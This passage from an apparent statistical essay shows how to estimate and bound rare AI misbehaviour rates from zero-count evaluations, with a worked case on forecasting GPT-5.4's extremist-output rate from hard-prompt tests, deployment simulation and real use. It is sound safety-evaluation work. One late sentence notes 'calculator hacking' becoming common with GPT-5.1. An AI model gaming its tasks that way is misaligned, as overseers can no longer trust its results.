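The medians are lower than the means because each posterior has a long tail of higher rates.

The means differ only because the priors differ. With no observed cases, the numerator of each mean is just a, which comes from the prior. N is far larger than a + b, so the mean is almost exactly a/N, and doubling a doubles the estimate. A larger sample lowers all the estimates but leaves their ratios almost unchanged. After 20 million turns with no cases, the uniform estimate would still be twice the Jeffreys estimate. If the sample had contained 100 cases, the two numerators would be 101 and 100.5, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

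The data can't settle the matter because a zero count barely distinguishes between rates that are well below the upper bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at another. Seeing no failures on 520 test prompts is 0.77 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it should hardly change anyone's view of which rate is correct.

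By the same calculation, 200,000 clean turns are less than 1% as probable at a rate of 5 per 100,000 as at 2.5, which is strong evidence against the higher rate. But they are 90% as probable at 0.1 per 100,000 as at 0.05, so someone who thought those two rates equally likely before the test should still think them about equally likely afterwards.

### The chance of a first case

A forecaster may also want to know how likely the behaviour is to appear at all in the next sample. Suppose the evaluator will grade 700,000 turns after release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, and the true rate stays the same. At a known rate θ the chance of no cases in M new turns would be (1 − θ)^M. Since the rate is unknown, the forecaster averages this quantity over the posterior distribution. For a beta posterior and large samples the average is close to

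P(no cases in M turns) ≈ [N / (N + M)]^a

With N = 200,000 and M = 700,000, the fraction in brackets is 2/9. Under the uniform prior, the chance of no cases in the second sample is 22%, so the chance of at least one is 78%. Under the Jeffreys prior, a is 1/2, so the chance of no cases is the square root of 2/9, or 47%, and the chance of at least one is 53%. If the second sample were the same size as the first, the chance of at least one case would be 50% under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior.

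Averaging over the possible rates gives a 53% chance of at least one case in 700,000 turns. Treating the Jeffreys mean of 0.25 per 100,000 as the true rate would overstate that chance at 83%. Both calculations give an expected 1.75 cases, but the averaged one combines a large chance of no cases with a small chance of a great many, whereas a fixed rate makes small positive counts much more likely.

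After a zero count, the rule of three gives 3 as an upper limit on the expected number of cases in a second sample of the same size. People also misuse it as a limit on the actual number, which varies by chance as well. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises this misuse. Under the uniform prior, the chance of more than k cases in the second sample is (1/2)^(k + 1), so the chance of three or fewer is 93.75% and the chance of four or fewer is 96.9%. Because the first figure falls short of 95%, the paper suggests a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

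The limit rises when the second sample is larger. For 700,000 turns after a clean 200,000, the 95% limit is 11 cases under the uniform prior and 7 under the Jeffreys prior. A count of 5 would therefore be consistent with an unchanged rate under either prior. If the second sample comes from a different model, the forecaster must also allow for a change in the rate, which raises these limits.

### The dispute over priors for zero events

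Statisticians often choose a prior meant to add as little information as possible, so that the data determine the result. With a zero count, the prior still has a large effect on the result, and statisticians disagree about which one to use.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) took up this dispute for zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. According to Kerman, they object to priors with a parameter below 1, including the Jeffreys prior, because such priors can affect the posterior too much. The density of these priors rises without limit as the rate approaches zero, so they favour very low rates before anyone has collected data. The Jeffreys prior gives a 0.2% chance to rates below 1 per 100,000, about 200 times the chance under the uniform prior. A zero count already favours low rates, and the prior lowers the estimate further.

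This affects the upper bounds. The Jeffreys bound in the example is 0.96 per 100,000, but at that rate 200,000 turns would still contain no cases 15% of the time. The bound would therefore miss a true rate just above it about 15% of the time, so by that measure it offers about 85% confidence. Tuyl and his co-authors found in a 2009 paper that, among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three.

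Geisser (1984), in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials*, gave another argument for the uniform prior. He argued that a forecaster who wants to be impartial should start with the possible results of the trials and derive the prior for the underlying rate from them. This leads to the uniform prior, which makes every possible count equally likely in advance. That is reasonable for a coin of unknown bias, but in the example it makes 150,000 extremist responses in 200,000 turns as likely as none.

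Kerman objects to the uniform prior on different grounds. When a large sample contains exactly one case, the uniform prior puts about 74% of the probability above the observed rate, so the estimate looks too high. His neutral prior keeps this share close to 50% whenever there is at least one case and one non-case. With no cases, the probability cannot be split evenly around the observed rate, because no true rate is below zero. His main argument therefore gives no particular support for 1/3 when the count is zero. Switching to the uniform prior would still create a different distortion as soon as the first case appeared.

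Winkler and colleagues reject both standard choices here. Any symmetric prior assigns a 50% chance to a rate above one half, and few people believe that a released model might write extremist propaganda in most of its responses. They argue that the forecaster should state a realistic prior instead. For the contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Fitting a beta distribution to those two judgements gives a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After 167 patients with no reactions, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the 95% bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

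The case for using such knowledge is persuasive, but this prior has odd consequences. At the old agent's risk, 167 patients would have had no reactions 78% of the time, so seeing none is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer. Yet the estimate falls to a seventh of its starting value. The fitted distribution also gives even odds that the risk is below about one in 700 million, which the two original judgements don't support. Very small values of a concentrate the distribution close to zero, so a forecaster who fits a prior this way should check its median as well.

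The prior's strength, a + b, matters as much as its mean. For example, a forecaster might expect 1 case per 100,000 turns, then observe 200,000 turns with no cases. If the prior has a strength of 10,000 turns, the estimate falls to 0.05 per 100,000. With a strength of 100,000 turns it falls to 0.33, and with a million, to 0.83. Forecasters can get both the mean and the strength from the records of other models or categories, which is safer than choosing them by intuition.

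A forecaster can test a proposed prior by checking how much a single case would change the estimate. The first case multiplies the estimate by about (a + 1)/a. With the uniform prior the estimate doubles, from 0.5 to 1.0 per 100,000, and with the Jeffreys prior it triples, from 0.25 to 0.75. With the contrast-agent prior, one reaction among the 167 patients would have multiplied the estimated risk by about 25. A forecaster who finds such a jump unreasonable should choose a prior with a larger a.

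Some disagreements about the prior may not affect the decision. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking an expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible, instead of for a complete distribution. For example, suppose a developer will add a safeguard if the expected rate exceeds 0.3 per 100,000. With 200,000 clean turns and a weak prior, the expected rate reaches that threshold at a = 0.6. The developer would leave the safeguard out under the Jeffreys or neutral prior and add it under the uniform prior, so they need to decide only whether a is above or below 0.6. In his reply to Eddings, Winkler similarly recommends that researchers choose a prior, report the results, and show how the decision would change under reasonable alternatives.

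### Adding half a case to each count

Jeffreys smoothing resembles the continuity correction, an older practice in medical statistics. Researchers who combine clinical trials often divide the odds of an event in the treated group by the odds in the control group. If one group has no events, this ratio is zero or undefined, so they add a constant, usually 0.5, to every cell of the trial's table of counts. When events are rare, the constant can change the result considerably.

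Simulations by Michael Sweeting, Alexander Sutton and Paul Lambert in *What to Add to Nothing?* (2004) showed that the usual correction can bias the combined result when the groups in a trial are very different in size.

The same bias can appear when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose graders find no cases in 200,000 turns from an old model and none in 700,000 turns from a new one. Jeffreys smoothing gives estimates of 0.25 and 0.07 cases per 100,000 turns. The new model appears 3.5 times safer only because its sample is 3.5 times larger. The larger sample justifies a lower upper bound for the new model, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour has become rarer.

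As an alternative, Sweeting and his co-authors considered adding constants in proportion to the size of each group. In this example the evaluator would add 0.22 cases to the smaller sample and 0.78 to the larger, giving an estimate of 0.11 per 100,000 for both models. This removes the artificial difference by assuming that the two rates are equal in the absence of evidence. That assumption is reasonable when comparing models, because the evaluator wants to avoid finding a difference that the data do not support. It would need a better justification for two separate forecasts.

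The smoothed estimate also depends on how many categories the evaluator uses. Suppose graders check the same 200,000 turns for twenty kinds of misbehaviour and find none. Adding half a case to each category gives twenty estimates of 0.25 per 100,000 turns, which sum to 5 per 100,000. If the evaluator treats all twenty as a single category, the estimate is 0.25 per 100,000 in total, and the exact 95% upper bound is 1.5 per 100,000. The sum of the separate estimates is more than three times that bound, although both come from the same data.

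This problem also affects the choice of prior for many categories at once. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, argues that a proposed "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some counts are zero and recommends keeping the uniform prior. However, with twenty empty categories and one category for acceptable responses, a uniform prior over the possible category proportions gives a combined misbehaviour rate of 10 per 100,000. Under that prior, the expected share of misbehaviour before seeing any data is twenty out of twenty-one responses, so it suits this task poorly. A forecaster who needs the total should estimate it directly from the combined count, then divide it among the categories if separate figures are needed.

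### Choosing which number to report

The best point forecast depends on how evaluators will score it. The posterior mean gives the lowest expected negative log-likelihood, the penalty that Williams and colleagues use in their main tests. If evaluators instead score the ratio between the forecast and the true rate, the median is usually better because it is equally likely to be too high or too low. In the example, the Jeffreys mean is 0.25 per 100,000 and the median is 0.11.

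The Jeffreys mean is a sensible default when the forecaster has no useful record from other models or categories. It predicts 1.75 cases in the next 700,000 turns, while the uniform mean predicts 3.5. The Jeffreys forecast has the better negative log-likelihood if two or fewer cases appear, and the uniform forecast does otherwise. If a relevant record exists, the forecaster should use an informative prior instead of either one and publish its two parameters so that others can repeat the calculation.

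An upper bound is a poor point forecast. A rate of 1.5 per 100,000 predicts 10.5 cases in 700,000 turns, six times as many as the Jeffreys mean. Using the bound to be cautious can also make a later calculation less cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound for the test's false-positive rate gave about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using the best available estimate, the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice, gave 5.3%.

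Evaluators can make the same mistake when they correct for false alarms. If they use an upper bound on the grader's false-alarm rate, they count more of the flagged turns as harmless, which lowers the estimated rate of misbehaviour.

For a safety claim, the exact one-sided bound is the better choice. The Jeffreys bound of 0.96 per 100,000 is lower and relies on a prior that a critic may reject. The exact bound of 1.5 per 100,000 requires no prior, though it still assumes independent turns and a reliable grader. The developer should state the confidence level and the number of turns alongside the bound, because the number of turns limits how strong the claim can be.

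A claim about one category that the developer chose in advance can use the 95% level. With several categories, the right level depends on how the developer chose them. If the developer named all twenty in advance and graders found no cases of any of them in the same 200,000 turns, the combined rate is below 1.5 per 100,000 turns at 95% confidence. Each category's rate is at most the combined rate, so the same bound covers every category without a stricter level.

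More often, graders find cases in some categories and none in others, and the developer then reports bounds for the empty ones. Selecting categories this way makes the reported bounds more likely to be wrong. Suppose all twenty categories had true rates just above 1.5 per 100,000. Each would have about a 5% chance of showing no cases, and if the counts were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one category showed none. The developer would then publish a bound below the true rate for that category.

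Dividing the permitted error among the categories prevents this, as Williams and colleagues did when they set a threshold for undiscovered types of misbehaviour. With m categories the bound becomes

θ < ln(m / 0.05) / N

Here m is the number of categories that could have had a zero count, including those in which graders found cases. For twenty categories, each bound has 99.75% confidence, and the limit doubles to 3.0 per 100,000. For a hundred, it would be 3.8. The developer needs the same correction when it tests each category on a separate sample and claims that all the bounds hold simultaneously.

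Adding these bounds gives a needlessly high limit on the total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining results from the rule of three makes the assessment more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. For example, twenty bounds of 1.5 per 100,000 add up to 30 per 100,000. But if graders checked the same 200,000 turns for all twenty categories and found nothing, the 95% bound on the total is still 1.5 per 100,000.

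## A worked case: the extremism forecast for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting GPT-5.4's rate of extremist output: a regression on Challenging Prompts scores, the previous model's rate in real use, and deployment simulation. All three forecasts were too low. The regression did worst, because no model had any failures on the test and so its only inputs were smoothed zeros. It predicted 0.1 cases per 100,000 turns, and the rate in real use was 4.6.

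The table shows the record for each model, using figures from Williams and colleagues.

| Model | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Simulation forecast, per 100,000 turns | Rate in real use, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | none | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The rates in real use come from small counts. GPT-5.4's rate corresponds to about 32 cases in 700,000 turns, which gives an exact 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.5 per 100,000. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 per 100,000, or about one case in a million turns, probably comes from a larger sample than the roughly 200,000 conversations the paper lists for that model, because a single case among 200,000 would already be a rate of 0.5 per 100,000.

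### The zero in the first forecast

OpenAI published its first forecast in the GPT-5.4 system card on 5 March 2026. The card compares GPT-5.2's responses with simulated responses from GPT-5.4. For extremism, OpenAI reported that 100.0000% of GPT-5.2's responses and 99.9991% of GPT-5.4's were free of violations. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was therefore 0.9 cases per 100,000 turns, while GPT-5.2 appeared to have none.

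GPT-5.2's scores in the other ten categories all match whole numbers of cases among about 55,400 turns, so that was probably the sample size for those categories. If the extremism sample was the same size, the exact 95% upper bound for GPT-5.2 was 5.4 per 100,000, and the Jeffreys estimate was 0.9 per 100,000. The paper later put the rate at 0.8 per 100,000. At that rate, a sample of 55,400 turns has a 64% chance of containing no cases, so the zero in the card was unsurprising.

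GPT-5.4's scores match a sample of about 219,000 turns with two cases of extremism. At that rate, the smaller GPT-5.2 sample would have contained half a case on average, so the card's figures gave almost no evidence about whether extremism was becoming more common.

OpenAI then made its simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, which raised the extremism figure to 1.3. GPT-5.4 was already in public use by then, but the researchers did not look at the results from that use until the next day.

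### Why the regression could not learn from zeros

The regression assumes that a model's failure rate on hard prompts predicts its rate in real use. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(rate in real use) = a × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + b

The slope, a, determines how much the predicted rate in real use changes with the failure rate on the test. If a is 1, doubling the test rate doubles the predicted rate. The intercept, b, sets the overall level. The researchers chose a and b to minimise the sum of the squared errors, then put GPT-5.4's test result into the equation to get a forecast.

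Applying this formula to the published rates reproduces the paper's forecasts in other categories. For harassment, it gives 47.5 cases per 100,000 turns, compared with a published forecast of 47.6 and an actual rate of 63.4.

For extremism, the regression had only zeros from the test. After Jeffreys smoothing, a model that passes all n prompts has a failure rate of

0.5 / (n + 1)

This number depends only on how many prompts the test contains. It is 0.93% for 53 prompts, the likely size of the extremism test, and would be 0.50% for 100 prompts, even if the model behaved the same way.

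If all three earlier models answered the same number of prompts, they have the same smoothed failure rate. The usual formula for the slope is

a = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) / Σ(x − mean x)²

where x is the logarithm of the test rate and y is the logarithm of the rate in real use. When every x is the same, both sums are zero and the slope is undefined. Infinitely many lines fit the three points equally well.

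Those lines all agree at the one test rate they share. If GPT-5.4 also answered the same number of prompts, each line would forecast the geometric mean of the three earlier rates in real use:

(0.1 × 2.0 × 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 0.5 per 100,000

A slope of zero gives the same answer, but the published forecast was 0.1. Either the number of prompts differed between models, or the researchers' code included a step that the formula omits.

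Suppose GPT-5 answered 60 prompts and the other two earlier models answered 53. GPT-5 would then have a slightly lower smoothed failure rate than the other two, and its rate in real use was much lower. The regression would therefore fit a strong relationship between the two rates, with a slope of about 21. The table shows the resulting forecasts for GPT-5.4 if it passed every prompt in tests of different sizes.

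| Number of prompts GPT-5.4 passed | Smoothed failure rate | Forecast, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98% | 4.2 |
| 53 | 0.93% | 1.3 |
| 60 | 0.82% | 0.1 |
| 65 | 0.76% | 0.02 |

The forecast changes by a factor of about 200 even though GPT-5.4 never fails a prompt. A forecast based on fifty prompts would have been nearly right, but only by coincidence.

If GPT-5.4's test were the only one with a different number of prompts, the slope would still be undefined. Some statistical software would nevertheless pick one of the lines that fit equally well, usually the one with the smallest coefficients. The forecast would then depend on that rule as well as on the number of prompts.

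This explanation is an inference from the published formula, since the paper doesn't give the prompt counts. Some evidence suggests that the test changed, however. In the GPT-5.5 card, published in April, OpenAI gave new scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in seven of the nine categories, while all of GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same. The largest revision was in non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.837 to 0.990. The older models' March scores may therefore have come from a different version of the test, or a different grader, than GPT-5.4's scores did.

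Smoothed zeros also distort forecasts when the regression can fit a slope, as it could for non-violent wrongdoing. The earlier models had failure rates between 7.7% and 16.3%, which gave a line with a slope of about 0.8. GPT-5.4 had no failures. Later scores suggest the test had about 300 prompts, which would make GPT-5.4's smoothed failure rate 0.17%, far below any earlier model's. Extending the line that far gives a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, which matches the published figure, but the actual rate was 11.4. If GPT-5.4 had passed 3,000 prompts, the forecast would have fallen to about 0.1.

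### Comparing the forecasts with the actual rate

The next table compares the forecasts for extremism with the outcome.

| Forecast | Rate per 100,000 turns | Expected cases in 700,000 turns | Actual rate divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on Challenging Prompts | 0.1 | 0.7 | 46 |
| Flat line through earlier rates | 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2's rate in real use, smoothed | 0.9 | 6 | 5 |
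| Deployment simulation | 1.3 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Actual result | 4.6 | 32 | 1 |

Deployment simulation came closest, but its forecast also relied on very few cases. The counts are inferred from rounded rates. Two cases in about 200,000 turns would give a smoothed rate of roughly 1.3 per 100,000, and the exact 95% interval for that count is 0.1 to 3.6. Four cases in about 336,000 turns would also fit, with an interval of 0.3 to 3.0, and that sample size agrees better with the paper's other forecasts for disallowed content. The actual rate of 4.6 lies above both intervals.

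The actual rate is also uncertain, so a fair comparison has to allow for chance in both samples. Suppose simulation and real use had the same underlying rate. Given the total number of cases in the two samples, the chance of finding so few in the simulation would be about 1% if there were two, or 0.3% if there were four. Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

It is possible that the low extremism count is due to chance, because extremism stands out partly because it has the second-largest simulation error among twenty categories. If each category independently had a 1% chance of such a low count, the chance of at least one would be 18%. With a 0.3% chance in each, it would be 6%.

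OpenAI has since published its own measure of how much error to expect from noise. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares simulations of a model already in use with that model's real rates. If the two samples contain k₁ and k₂ cases, and the underlying rates are equal, the observed rates should differ by less than this factor about 90% of the time:

e^(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

The limit is a factor of 3.3 for 2 and 32 cases, and 2.4 for 4 and 32 cases. The extremism forecast was wrong by a factor of about 3.5, which exceeds both limits, though it only slightly exceeds the first.

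Differences between the simulated and real products probably account for part of the extremism error. Without those differences, no category's error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so changes in users' conversations could explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the extremism error. The product differences would then explain the rest, a factor of at least 1.4. These figures are approximate because they come from small counts.

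Grading errors are another possible explanation for the gap. When GPT-5.5 scored badly on the hate test, OpenAI found that the grader had penalised it for translating offensive text at a user's request, which OpenAI's policy allows. A grader could make the same mistake with translations of extremist material. That would inflate the rate in real use, but the same grader also labelled the simulated responses, so the mistake could explain the gap only if such requests became more common after release or if GPT-5.4 handled them differently in the real product. Someone could check for this mistake by reading the 32 flagged responses.

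### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues also tested whether each method could predict if a category would become more or less common. For simulation, they compared the simulated rates of the old and new models. The rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 for GPT-5.1, fell from 1.9 to 1.3 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 0.8 to 1.3 for GPT-5.4. The rate in real use moved in the same direction all three times.

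This is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulation forecast was 1.3 for every new model, but their real rates ranged from 0.8 to 4.6. For GPT-5.4, the increase from 0.8 to 1.3 probably represents only one or two extra cases, which would not count as a meaningful change under OpenAI's newer method. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how easily chance could produce a difference between two small counts, to compare simulated counts, and reported differences that were significant at the 10% level. An increase from one case to two, or from two to four, is far from significant at that level.

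Challenging Prompts did not predict whether extremism would rise or fall, because both the old and new models always had a failure rate of zero. The paper records each of these results as a tie and marks it as incorrect. That rule is reasonable for measuring how often a method correctly predicts a rise or fall, but it gives the same score to a test that makes no prediction and a test that predicts the wrong direction.

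The choice affects the paper's main comparison. Among categories whose real rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of Challenging Prompts' six errors were the extremism ties. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 16. Without the three extremism comparisons, the difference nearly disappears, because simulation drops to 17 of 24 while Challenging Prompts stays at 16.

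### The effect of one category on the comparison of methods

Extremism also had a large effect on the comparison of forecast rates. The researchers scored each method by negative log-likelihood, a penalty for making the observed count improbable. For small rates, the difference in penalty per turn between two forecasts p₁ and p₂, when the observed rate is r, is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) − r × log(p₁ / p₂)

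If p₁ is the simulation forecast and p₂ is the regression forecast, a negative difference favours simulation. The published difference for extremism is −1.18 × 10⁻⁴. Solving the equation for p₂ shows that the regression forecast was closer to 0.08 per 100,000 before rounding, or about 60 times too low.

The differences across the nine categories add up to −5.49 × 10⁻⁴. Extremism accounts for 21% of this net advantage for simulation, although it made up less than 2% of the violations that graders found in those categories. Non-violent wrongdoing, the other category in which GPT-5.4 had no test failures, contributed −2.07 × 10⁻⁴. Together, the two categories account for 59% of the advantage.

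The significance test also depends on extremism. The researchers reversed the signs of the nine differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average favoured simulation at least as strongly as it did in the real data. This happened in 24 of 512 combinations, giving a p-value of 0.047. Without extremism, the count is 24 of 256, giving a p-value of 0.094, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had cautioned that the original result was not confirmatory, because they corrected the regression after seeing the outcomes.

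Simulation would still have done better against a more sensible forecast from the older data. Replacing the regression's forecast for extremism with the flat-line estimate of 0.5 would shrink that category's contribution to about −0.35 × 10⁻⁴ and bring the total to about −4.7 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison supports simulation over this particular regression, but it exaggerates the weakness of hard prompts because it includes a forecast that contained no information from them.

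### What the forecaster should have done

Before fitting the regression, the forecaster should have checked whether the earlier models' test results contained any failures. They contained none, so the test could not show how failures on hard prompts relate to failures in real use, and the forecaster should have left the test out. That left the earlier models' rates in real use and the simulation of GPT-5.4 as evidence.

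That evidence pointed to a rate of around 1 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's smoothed rate was 0.9, and the two simulations of GPT-5.4 gave 0.9 and 1.3. The flat-line estimate was lower, at 0.5, mainly because GPT-5's rate was unusually low. Without GPT-5, the estimate would have been 1.3. A forecast of 1.3 was therefore reasonable, and no obvious way of combining these figures would have produced 4.6.

OpenAI's other test results for extremism would not have helped the forecast much. In a test that combined text with images, OpenAI found extremism failures in 0.9% of responses from GPT-5.1, 1.3% from GPT-5.2 and 0.5% from GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the rate in real use rose more than fivefold.

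The faster "Instant" models, which OpenAI tests separately from the Thinking models discussed here, also occasionally failed on Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant reported an extremism score of 0.981 for GPT-5.2 Instant, which would be one failure in 53 prompts. These results were a warning that related models could produce extremist output, but they did not show how often that would happen in ordinary use.

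A wider range would have improved the forecast most. The rate of extremism had already risen by a factor of 17.9 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fallen by a factor of 2.5 with GPT-5.2, so a further fourfold or fivefold change would not have been extraordinary.

If the logarithms of the three earlier rates came from a normal distribution, the 80% prediction range for the next model would be about 0.02 to 15 per 100,000, with an 18% chance of a rate of 4.6 or higher. This calculation is rough because it ignores the sampling error in each rate, and three models are too few to justify much confidence in that distribution. It is still more realistic than a single forecast of 0.1.

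A larger simulation would have reduced the sampling error, but not the error caused by differences between the simulated environment and the real product. For example, if the simulation's underlying rate was 1.3 per 100,000 turns, a sample of two million turns would have produced about 26 cases and an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.9, which is narrower but still well below the actual rate.

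## Carrying the evidence over to a new model

Suppose graders have checked 200,000 turns from each of the last three models and found no cases of some behaviour. To forecast the rate for a fourth model, the forecaster has to assume how it relates to the rates for the first three. The simplest assumption, called complete pooling, is that all four models share one rate. The three samples then count as a single sample of 600,000 turns, and the 95% upper bound on the rate falls from 1.5 to 0.5 per 100,000 turns.

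The zeros themselves do not support that assumption. If the three rates are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and each sample has N turns, the chance of finding no cases at all is about

e^(−N(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃))

The formula depends only on the sum of the three models' rates, so the data limit the sum to 1.5 per 100,000 and the average to 0.5. One model could have a rate of 1.4 and the other two rates near zero. The fourth model's rate does not appear in the formula, so without a further assumption the data put no limit on it.

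Pooling data from earlier models would have underestimated the rate of extremism in GPT-5.4. If each earlier model's rate came from 200,000 turns, the three models before GPT-5.4 had about six cases in total in real use. Pooling them gives an upper bound of 2.0 per 100,000 turns, less than half of GPT-5.4's actual rate of 4.6.

### Discounting older data

A forecaster who doubts that the models share a rate can give the older turns less weight. The power prior, a method from clinical trials, does this by raising the likelihood of the older data to a power α between 0 and 1:

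new prior ∝ starting prior × (likelihood of the older data)^α

At α = 1 the older turns count in full, and at α = 0 they do not count at all. For outcomes that either happen or don't, *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the result in closed form. If the starting prior is Beta(a, b), the older sample has K₀ cases in N₀ turns and the new sample has K cases in N turns, the posterior is

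Beta(a + K + αK₀, b + (N − K) + α(N₀ − K₀))

When both counts are zero, this becomes Beta(a, b + N + αN₀), so each older turn has a fraction α of the weight of a new one. The table assumes 600,000 clean turns from the three older models and 200,000 clean simulated turns from the new one.

| α | Effective number of turns | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 | Jeffreys mean, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
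| 0 | 200,000 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 260,000 | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 800,000 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

The zero counts from older models lower the bound whenever α is above zero. A forecaster who suspects that the new model is worse than its predecessors can't express that suspicion through α, because the most pessimistic setting, α = 0, just ignores the older models.

The data contain very little information about α, so the forecaster cannot rely on them to choose it. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, studied what happens when the forecaster gives α a prior of its own. Even if the new data match the old perfectly and both samples are very large, a Beta(p, q) prior for α only moves to about Beta(p + 1/2, q). For two samples of equal size with no observed cases, a Jeffreys prior for the rate and a uniform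 prior for α, the same calculation raises the average α only from 0.50 to 0.58, and larger samples would not change that.

Pawel and colleagues explain this result intuitively by noting that similarity is a property of the data sets, and there are only two of them, however many observations each contains. A forecaster can learn how similar models are only by comparing many models or many categories. Without those comparisons, it is better to fix α in advance and repeat the calculation with other values, a check that *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* also describes.

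### Letting the rate drift

A forecaster can also allow the rate to change with each release, in either direction:

log θ(new) = log θ(old) + δ, where δ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here σ is the typical size of a change in the natural log of the rate, so the rate typically changes by a factor of e^σ. This approach resembles the commensurate prior in medical statistics, which *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) describes as a normal distribution centred on the old study's parameter.

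The value of σ can come from other categories. Williams and colleagues list the rates in real use of nine categories for four successive models, which gives 27 changes. The root mean square of their logarithms is

σ = √(sum of squared log changes / 27) = √(19.4 / 27) ≈ 0.85

or a factor of 2.3. Without extremism, it is √(7.2 / 24) ≈ 0.55, or a factor of 1.7. Extremism supplies only three of the 27 changes but 63% of the sum of squares, mostly because of its jump with GPT-5.1.

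A normal variable has a 95% chance of staying below 1.645 standard deviations, so the one-sided allowance for drift is e^(1.645σ). That is a factor of 4.0 with extremism and 2.5 without it. If the previous model had no cases in 200,000 turns, its upper bound is 1.5 per 100,000, and the bound for the new model becomes

1.5 × 4.0 ≈ 6.0 per 100,000

or 3.7 if the forecaster leaves extremism out of the estimate of σ.

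Multiplying the two limits is usually conservative, because the old rate and the drift are unlikely to be near their limits at the same time. If they are independent and the forecaster starts with a uniform prior for the old rate, the new rate has about a 1% chance of exceeding the product. The 95% limit calculated from both uncertainties together is 2.7 per 100,000 with extremism and 2.0 without it. If they are not independent, the two 5% risks could add up to 10%, so the product guarantees only 90% confidence.

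Drift also raises the best estimate. Rises and falls by the same factor are equally likely in this model, so the median stays the same, but a fourfold rise adds more to the mean than a fourfold fall removes. The mean grows by a factor of e^(σ²/2), which raises the Jeffreys estimate from 0.25 to 0.36 per 100,000 when σ is 0.85.

The extremism forecast for GPT-5.4 can be used as a test, with data available at the time. The 18 earlier changes give a σ of 0.92 and an allowance of 4.5. Multiplying GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 by 4.5 gives a limit of 3.6, somewhat below the actual rate of 4.6. However, GPT-5.2's rate came from only a few cases, and using an upper bound on it would have raised the limit above 4.6.

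The estimate of σ is less certain than it would be with 27 independent changes, because the changes come from only three releases and categories may move together. Extremism, hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. If every category in a release moved together, there would be only three independent observations. The multiplier would then rise from 1.645 to 2.35, and the bound from 6.0 to about 11 per 100,000.

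Sampling error, by contrast, inflates σ, because even two samples from an unchanged model would give different rates. If each earlier model's rates came from 200,000 turns, sampling error would account for about a quarter of the mean squared change outside extremism. Removing it would lower σ from 0.55 to 0.48 and the bound from 3.7 to 3.3.

A behaviour can also be new. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, and multiplying the earlier, near-zero rate by any plausible factor would not have predicted how common it became. A drift model describes changes in the rate of a behaviour that the earlier model already showed, even if too rarely to observe.

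### Using several earlier models

If the changes from one release to the next were independent, the typical change over two releases would be √2 times the change over one. Excluding extremism, the typical change over one release is 0.55, so the change over two would be 0.78, but the published rates give 0.51. With extremism included, the typical change falls from 0.85 over one release to 0.70 over two.

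The rates therefore seem to vary around a fairly stable level for each category, although there are only two overlapping two-release comparisons per category. If that pattern is real, an older model's record is nearly as informative as the latest one's, and the forecaster can combine them:

log θ(model) = m + ε, where ε ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The level m belongs to the category, and τ measures how far individual models vary around it. The difference between two models has variance 2τ², so τ is σ/√2, or 0.60. With three earlier models, the new model's log rate differs from their average with a standard deviation of τ√(1 + 1/3). The bound is then the pooled bound of 0.5 multiplied by an allowance for this variation:

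0.5 × e^(1.645 × 0.60 × √(4/3)) ≈ 1.6 per 100,000

The table compares the bounds for a fourth model after three clean samples of 200,000 turns, before anyone has simulated it.

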